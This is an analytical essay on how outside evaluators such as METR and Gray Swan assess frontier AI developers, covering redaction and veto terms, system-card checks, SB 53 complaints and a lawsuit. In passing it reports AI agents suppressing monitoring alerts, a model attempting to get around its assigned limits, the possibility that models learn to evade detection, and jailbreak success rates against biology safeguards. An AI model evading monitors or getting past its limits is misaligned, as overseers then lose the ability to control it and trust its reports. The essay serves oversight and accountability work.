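The review also took nine weeks from its official start, partly because METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered. Such a review can improve the next risk report, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the newest model.

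### The reviews of October and November

METR reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report. According to METR's *Updates* page, the review of the misalignment section came out on October 20. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, apparently about this review, sums it up as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR had taken much the same position in May.

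The review of the automated research section, published on November 5, was harsher. METR read the public report, a private version of it and other internal data. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR had mostly disputed what Anthropic inferred from its evidence. This time METR thought the public report gave a misleading picture of how fast research was moving, which nobody could have established from that report alone. The understatement may not have been deliberate, since researchers at both organizations are unsure how to interpret the data.

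On the same day, METR published a redacted version of its 11-week study of how fast Anthropic was developing its systems. The study found that the pace had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that this estimate covers only well-specified tasks and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and understood that the company's models mostly assisted researchers and did not yet work fully on their own. This is close to the possibility that Anthropic's February argument had left out.

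The terms differed from those in May. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material, if a German translation on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, is accurate. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

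Two of METR's findings show the effect of the redactions. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure, based on Anthropic's own benchmark index, was 1.9 times because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Readers can compare the two figures and see that the unreleased models make a modest difference. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it warned that its view had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the analysis of these bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers have less evidence for judging this finding, even though METR was less sure of it.

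The redactions also make it harder to settle any disagreement about Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company had probably already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of where it stood under the policy. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, outsiders will have to choose between them without most of the evidence.

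It is hard to say which terms serve readers better. In May, readers could follow each of METR's objections, but only because Anthropic chose not to block them. In November, METR could state an unwelcome conclusion, but readers had to take much of it on trust. A right to redact seems less of a problem than a right to block, as long as the evaluator can describe what is missing, because the public at least learns that there is an issue to debate.

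### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried another arrangement earlier in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and on May 19 it published one report on all four.

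According to METR, the terms of publication were as follows:

- No company could veto the public report.
- Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and could ask METR to make others anonymous.
- METR sent all four a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not as a request for approval. It then made small edits for accuracy or to add information.
- Until it had approved the use of its non-public information, a company could leave the pilot without anyone announcing that it had taken part.

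Because companies could leave silently, readers can conclude nothing about those missing from the report. xAI, for example, might have declined, never received an invitation or left partway through, and the report would look the same. Readers also can't know whether the four remaining companies are typical, because those with the most to hide had the best reason to leave. METR allowed silent exits to get companies to take part in something new, which is understandable for a pilot. A regular assessment would be more useful if companies had to commit publicly before METR saw any evidence.

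In the redaction statement at the head of the report, METR said it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. It explained in a footnote that it mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not qualify the statement to account for them. Those details might have helped someone who wanted to reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

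METR also admitted that it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a reader choosing between their products might want them.

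A commenter on METR's summary thought this footnote might be the most important part of the report, because "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true of a voluntary pilot that most people hadn't heard of. It may be less true since September, when Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised to host outside evaluators. If METR walked out now, the company would have to explain why.

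METR stands by its conclusions and lists its own compromises more plainly than evaluators usually do. It considers the process an improvement on earlier arrangements but not robust accountability, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

### Recording the developer's response

An evaluator's criticism is more useful if readers can find out what the developer did about it. METR's review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss is a good example. OpenAI ran experiments to see whether a malicious person could retrain gpt-oss to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the plan for these experiments and made 17 recommendations.

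OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, so its review was not an endorsement of the release.

METR classified six recommendations as urgent. Several concern ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the expert baseline.

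| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run more checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and retested all models | Implemented |
| Train the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added artificial protocols with deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Show how biology and cyber scores rise with more computing power during the test | Did so for one evaluation | Implemented |
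| State what computing power, skills and data a low-resource attacker would have | Defined its threat model in the published paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for classing a model as High | Described a "holistic process", and later mentioned internal thresholds that it did not share | Partly addressed |

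With this record, readers can disagree with METR as well as with OpenAI. They might think, for example, that results for one evaluation do not fully satisfy a request that covered both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said in its model card that it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR counted 8, perhaps because it treated the request for clear criteria as only partly met.

OpenAI had to approve this review, and it asked METR to remove one passage. In discussing its request for clear criteria, METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions. But the passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully carried out, so readers lost some evidence on the point where they most needed it. A year later, OpenAI did disclose indicative thresholds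 for biology tests in its GPT-6 Astra card. METR's request may have contributed to this, as may other requests.

### Do companies act on the findings?

Most evaluations have no such record. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looks for public evidence that companies respond to what evaluators find. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

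They then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to what might be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. They documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

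The 86% figure probably overstates the share of warnings that companies ignored, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem without saying so would count as not responding, even if the evaluator reported the fix. Evaluators and developers sometimes solve problems before release, as SecureBio and OpenAI did with the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had stopped refusing biology requests.

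That uncertainty is a good reason to want documented responses. A bank that reads about a flaw in a model needs to know whether the flaw still exists, and it can't tell if the developer fixes it without saying so. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up. In the US, for example, the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to recommendations from federal accident investigators, and must give reasons for refusing any of them. A similar rule for AI developers would add little work, since OpenAI had already told METR which recommendations on gpt-oss it rejected and why.

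### Evaluators that need no permission

An evaluator can avoid vetoes and redactions by testing models that anyone can use. METR does this occasionally. It marks 19 of the 22 assessments on its research page as partnerships and 3 as having no company involvement. Those three all cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests public models on a larger scale. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had results for 78 models in early December 2026. The company writes its own tests, keeps the questions private and says it publishes every result. Developers cannot hold back unfavorable reports, so readers do not have to wonder which are missing. Readers can also compare companies, which METR avoided in its Frontier Risk Report. For example, a single attack got past the safeguards against biological misuse 2.9% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra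 and 6.2% of the time for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

Even at a success rate of 2.9% per attempt, someone who made 24 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan also runs public competitions to find new attacks. In one from November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and about 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once, so a typical attacker may do worse than the average rate suggests and a skilled one much better.

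Outside testers see the model with its safeguards on, as customers do. They usually can't turn the safeguards off, and they often can't read the model's raw reasoning. They would have missed the problem that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, because the full safeguards concealed it. Outside testers also can't see unreleased models, internal incidents or how a company monitors its own agents. Public tests could not have shown that Anthropic's research was accelerating as METR described.

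Evaluators may also need legal protection. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, objected that leading companies' terms of service did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. Researchers who tried risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

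An evaluator that works without permission may still not be fully independent of developers. Gray Swan's list of changes for December 2 mentions a credit to Meta, which also develops models, on Gray Swan's test for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). Readers therefore have reason to ask about money and help from developers here too.

### Why developers want to read the report first

One good reason for developers to ask for a draft before publication is accuracy, because an outsider can easily misunderstand an internal system. METR corrected small errors in its Frontier Risk Report after companies read the draft, and earlier in the year it dropped several objections to Anthropic's sabotage report after Anthropic answered its questions. The exchange can also expose the developer's mistakes. METR learned about the missing survey answer from its correspondence with Anthropic.

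Security is the second reason. If an evaluator publishes a way around a filter before the developer can fix it, attackers may use it first. Software researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. AI developers can reasonably expect the same, provided the delay has a limit.

Confidentiality affects what evaluators get to see. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessments to be "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", and a company that expects its secrets to be published will share fewer of them. Anthropic would probably not have let METR examine results for unreleased models without a right to redact them.

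Each of these needs can justify giving a developer some control over a report, but they don't usually require a veto. The developer can prevent errors by reading the draft and sending comments. A short delay gives it time to fix flaws before the report describes them, and redactions protect secrets. Redaction is harder when the conclusion itself is secret, such as the existence of an unreleased model with a new ability. Even then, the developer and evaluator could postpone the report or publish the conclusion in more general terms.

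The best argument for a veto is that a company may refuse an outside review without one, and a review under a veto is better than no review. METR agreed to give Anthropic a veto while the two were still piloting their process. The argument gets weaker each time a company goes through a review without using its veto.

Larkspur's contract with Pellworth, one of the two organizations that attacked its biology filters, could include these terms:

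> Pellworth may announce that it is testing Larkspur 4. It will send us its draft report seven days before publication. We may point out errors and remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Pellworth will mark each removal and state whether the missing text mattered to its conclusions. We may delay the description of an unfixed flaw for up to 30 days, but we may not block the report or change its conclusions. If we disagree with the report, we will publish a reply. Within 60 days, we will list each recommendation, what we did about it, and our reasons if we did nothing.

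Larkspur's communications team might still dislike the report, but it would have to argue with Pellworth in public.

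## Judging a published summary

People who read a system card have neither the model nor the company's records. They can still learn a good deal by comparing the card with the company's framework, with the product customers get, and with whatever the evaluators published themselves. These checks start with the quickest:

1. Compare the document's date with the day anyone outside the company could first use the model, including preview customers.
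2. List the risks that the developer's framework names, and mark the ones the document covers.
3. Find the reported result behind each conclusion. If the company only compares the model with an earlier one, look up the earlier result too.
4. Check which version of the model produced each result, with which safeguards, and compare it with the version on sale.
5. Write down what the company claims each evaluator did. The claim is precise enough if the evaluator could confirm or deny it in a sentence.
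6. Look for marked redactions, and for a reason at each one.
7. Read the evaluators' own accounts, including later ones, and look for contradictions.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 is good for practice because METR published a summary of its own evaluation the same day. Many readers will stop after the card's executive summary, so it makes sense to start there.

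The card looks punctual, since it has the same date, September 22, as the release announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But the announcement also describes an early tester who completed a 680,000-line code migration with the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a developer at the software company Clio who left the model working overnight on six of the company's code repositories. Access mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under California law, but these customers seem to have done real work with Opus 5.5 as well. A strict reader would ask Anthropic when early access began and on what terms.

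The executive summary covers all three threat models from Anthropic's August Risk Report, as well as cybersecurity. Anthropic assessed the model under both its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a reader has to check the card against both. The summary's passage on weapons covers chemical and biological ones, so a reader would have to look elsewhere for radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equals or beats Claude Mythos 5.1 on every test in the card, and that the company sees no sign of "novel offensive capabilities". Anthropic does not state a threshold there, so it is hard to tell how close the model came to a level that would worry it.

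The third check, on results, exposes the most problems. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. It reasoned that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The word "several" leaves open whether Opus 5.5 overcame some of the other weaknesses, and if it did, readers need to know which.

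A comparison of ability also leaves out price and speed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted similar reasoning for that model in July, provided Anthropic had confirmed that the lower price and higher speed didn't change the conclusion. According to Help Net Security, Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, so the same budget buys 25% more tokens, and it produces them over 30% faster.

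On AI research, Anthropic wrote that its measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR estimated in November, the speedup due to AI would be about 1.8 times, and Anthropic's sentence could still be true. METR's range for the whole speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, would put AI's part between about 1.2 and 2.6 times, which includes Anthropic's 2× threshold. Mowshowitz recalls that the card's own estimate was a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Including that number would have made the executive summary more useful.

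The "low" misalignment rating comes from a Risk Report that covers the period up to July 15, ten weeks before the release. Anthropic has newer evidence. Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far on its automated behavior audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios. In another test, the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic described every attempt as minor and self-reported. These results are encouraging, but METR warned in June, about OpenAI's models, that a drop in visible misbehavior could also mean a model had learned to evade detection.

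Anthropic is careful to say which version of Opus 5.5 it tested. It discloses that it ran its tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, and that one test used a variant with reduced safety training. It also published the unflattering result that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in these tests less often than any other model in the comparison. For ordinary customers, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the cyber scores are most relevant to verified security professionals with broader access and to attackers who defeat the rerouting.

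METR's role is clear, but Frontier Design's is not. The executive summary's paragraph on AI research refers only to "external testing". The announcement names both organizations among the evaluators, but its introduction does not describe what Frontier Design tested or found. METR states that it worked under an unpaid agreement and had access through Anthropic's API for 10 business days. That is longer than Apollo Research and AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR used five tasks, including a budget version of a competition in training a small language model quickly. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR could confirm or deny each of these statements about its work.

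The executive summary has no marked redactions, but this is weak evidence that nothing was left out, because text can be omitted without being marked. The edits to METR's text are more relevant. METR discloses that Anthropic could edit its draft, but doesn't specify in its note on independence what Anthropic changed. In its account of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that OpenAI's review had not altered METR's conclusions or tone, and the same assurance would have helped here.

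Anthropic's claim that external testing was "consistent with" its conclusion on AI research is fair, because METR's two questions were close to the ones Anthropic was answering. But METR did not assess the model's alignment, so its evaluation is not evidence for the "low" misalignment rating.

METR's dated list of publications includes a November criticism of how the August Risk Report described the acceleration. A reader who stopped checking in September would have found no contradiction, but the criticism is a reason to reopen the card's conclusion on AI research. The other conclusions have held up better, although the one on novel weapons still needs the missing detail.

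### Failures that recur

Before California's SB 53 took effect, developers commonly published model cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental release in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, calling a release experimental would not excuse a late report if outsiders could already use the model. GPT-4.1 would be a harder case, because whether it needed a report would depend on how much computing power OpenAI had used and whether the model was a substantial modification of an earlier one.

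A card can also appear on time without the document that supports it. The changelog in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the company was already correcting the card on February 6, 2026, but it didn't publish the accompanying Sabotage Risk Report until February 10. Until then, readers had the card without the full argument about sabotage. The changelog also shows that Anthropic had described an earlier commitment as applying to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, then changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matched the original promise. The added word narrowed the commitment, and few people would have noticed the change without a changelog.

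Changes to thresholds are easy to miss for the same reason. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, pointed out that Anthropic called its narrower threshold for novel weapons a revision in its policy but a clarification in the card. A reader who trusted the card would have thought the standard was unchanged. Readers can catch such a change by quickly comparing the threshold's wording in two successive cards.

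Some conclusions are no longer supported by a test. Mowshowitz, discussing the Claude Opus 5 card, complained that the model had saturated the tests of autonomy and that Anthropic was "going on vibes", and he saw no sign of a fix. METR (2026) had made a more formal version of this complaint in May about Anthropic's February report. When a company has only judgment to rely on, it should name the people who made the judgment and report how far they disagreed, because readers can't repeat a judgment as they could a test.

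Companies also name evaluators without reporting what they found, as Anthropic did in its announcement, or report findings without naming the evaluators, as OpenAI did with the four organizations that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards. Either way, the reader can't look up the evaluator's own account of the work.

### Alleged breaches in California

The first public complaint under SB 53 seems to have come in February 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and it did not think this model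 could.

By September, the Midas Project was alleging at least three breaches that year, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. It provides for assessing every new model for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
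- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

Each risk is supposed to get a tier from one to three, and the tier determines the safeguards. The Midas Project found no tiers, and no sections matching the four risks, in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices align with regulation. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, which OpenAI's incidents during the summer had made the most pressing risk.

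The strength of the complaint depends on which document legally counts as OpenAI's framework. If it is the newer one, OpenAI either assigned the tiers and left results out of its summaries, or didn't assign them and broke its own rule. If it is the Preparedness Framework, the complaint is much weaker. No court has decided which document counts. Still, the Midas Project found the discrepancy by reading public documents, and anyone could have done the same by listing the risks in the framework and looking for them in the card.

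Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against OpenAI, but apparently not on these complaints. His office subpoenaed the company in October and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents during development and testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

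Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still be relevant because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. The state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct and court orders that would change how OpenAI works. These could matter far more to the company than either penalty.

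The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

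Some of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own disclosures. The company told Bonta's office about the 80 incidents, and he also cited its October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that it is safer to write less, but a company caught hiding such incidents would have a much harder time arguing that its safety statements were honest.

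### Scoring the developers

Several groups have tried to assess developers more systematically. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The work came from the nonprofit SaferAI, which took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputes a score can point to the exact sentence it disagrees with.

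Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% | 55 |
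| Treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The ceiling is more informative than the ranking because at least one AI company has already put each practice behind it in writing. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which requires no new scientific method. The low ceiling for analysis suggests that even the best companies don't yet know how to do it well, or at least don't commit to it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

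Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, that scoring involves judgment, and that companies might not do what they write. For example, when the study appeared in December 2025, Anthropic's biological classifiers still did not cover contractors' chats, and even a close reading of its framework could not have revealed this. The benchmark is also partly SaferAI's own, since Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was lead author of the risk management proposal behind the criteria. A company could reasonably argue that a young industry shouldn't be graded like nuclear power, though this would not explain why it scored lower than its competitors.

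The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, and AI Lab Watch both look beyond the frameworks. Gray Swan's tracker scores the models themselves rather than the documents. The framework scores show what a company has promised and the tracker shows how a model behaves, but neither shows whether the company was honest in a particular system card.

Scores do have one useful effect, which is to give companies a reason to make specific promises. Such promises are risky under SB 53 because they make a company easier to accuse of breaking them. OpenAI would have faced no complaint about missing tiers if its framework had never mentioned tiers. Stelling and colleagues give low marks for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", so a company can raise its score by being more specific.

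### Whether disclosure is enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed SB 53 as a first step but argued in November 2025 that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. ARI said the law provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments and sets no standard those commitments must meet. It also argued that Congress would find it hard to update such a law as quickly as a state legislature can. ARI added that the law doesn't provide for emergencies, so a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The company's own framework might create such a duty, but ARI points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

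Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, published in September 2025 just after lawmakers cut third-party audits from the bill, predicted that catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. The first year has gone a little better, because the Midas Project, an outside group, needed only published documents. But outsiders can find only missing sections and contradictions by reading such documents. METR needed internal data, which Anthropic provided voluntarily, to find that Anthropic's August report understated the pace of research.

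The argument for letting developers choose their own methods starts with the fact that little is known about how to test these models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, but if they wait, society stays exposed to serious risks. The report defends SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law lets companies, which have much of the expertise, choose their own practices and requires them to disclose the evidence.

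Recent experience supports the worry about acting too early. Suppose California had required every developer in 2025 to report METR's time horizon, then one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do. By June 2026, the law would have required a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that METR itself did not trust. That November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

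This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against requiring someone to check what companies publish. Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028 without prescribing any tests. An auditor can check whether a company ran the test it described, on the model version it named, before the date it gave, even if experts disagree about what the test proves. Many of the practices that Stelling and colleagues found missing, such as internal audit, don't depend on the state of the science either.

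Ziosi and colleagues also want verification, so they are closer to ARI than they first appear. They ask California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and assessment, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. But they read the existing law differently from ARI, saying that the approach behind SB 53 already empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. ARI's reading seems closer to the text. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries and the Attorney General can sue, but SB 53 doesn't assign either of them to test models.

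Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organizations with an interest in the outcome, as the report discloses. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball, who advised the group, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another contributor, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, an evaluator that would probably gain work from a larger market for assessments. These interests favor different conclusions, so they don't suggest an obvious bias, but readers should know about them when the report recommends trusting companies or expanding evaluation.

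A legally required auditor would still miss some of the most important problems. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic ran its staff survey and followed its policy, and then passed the February report. Finding the gap in the report's argument took people who understand AI research. Lawmakers can require that kind of review, but they can't write a checklist for it, and qualified reviewers will sometimes disagree.
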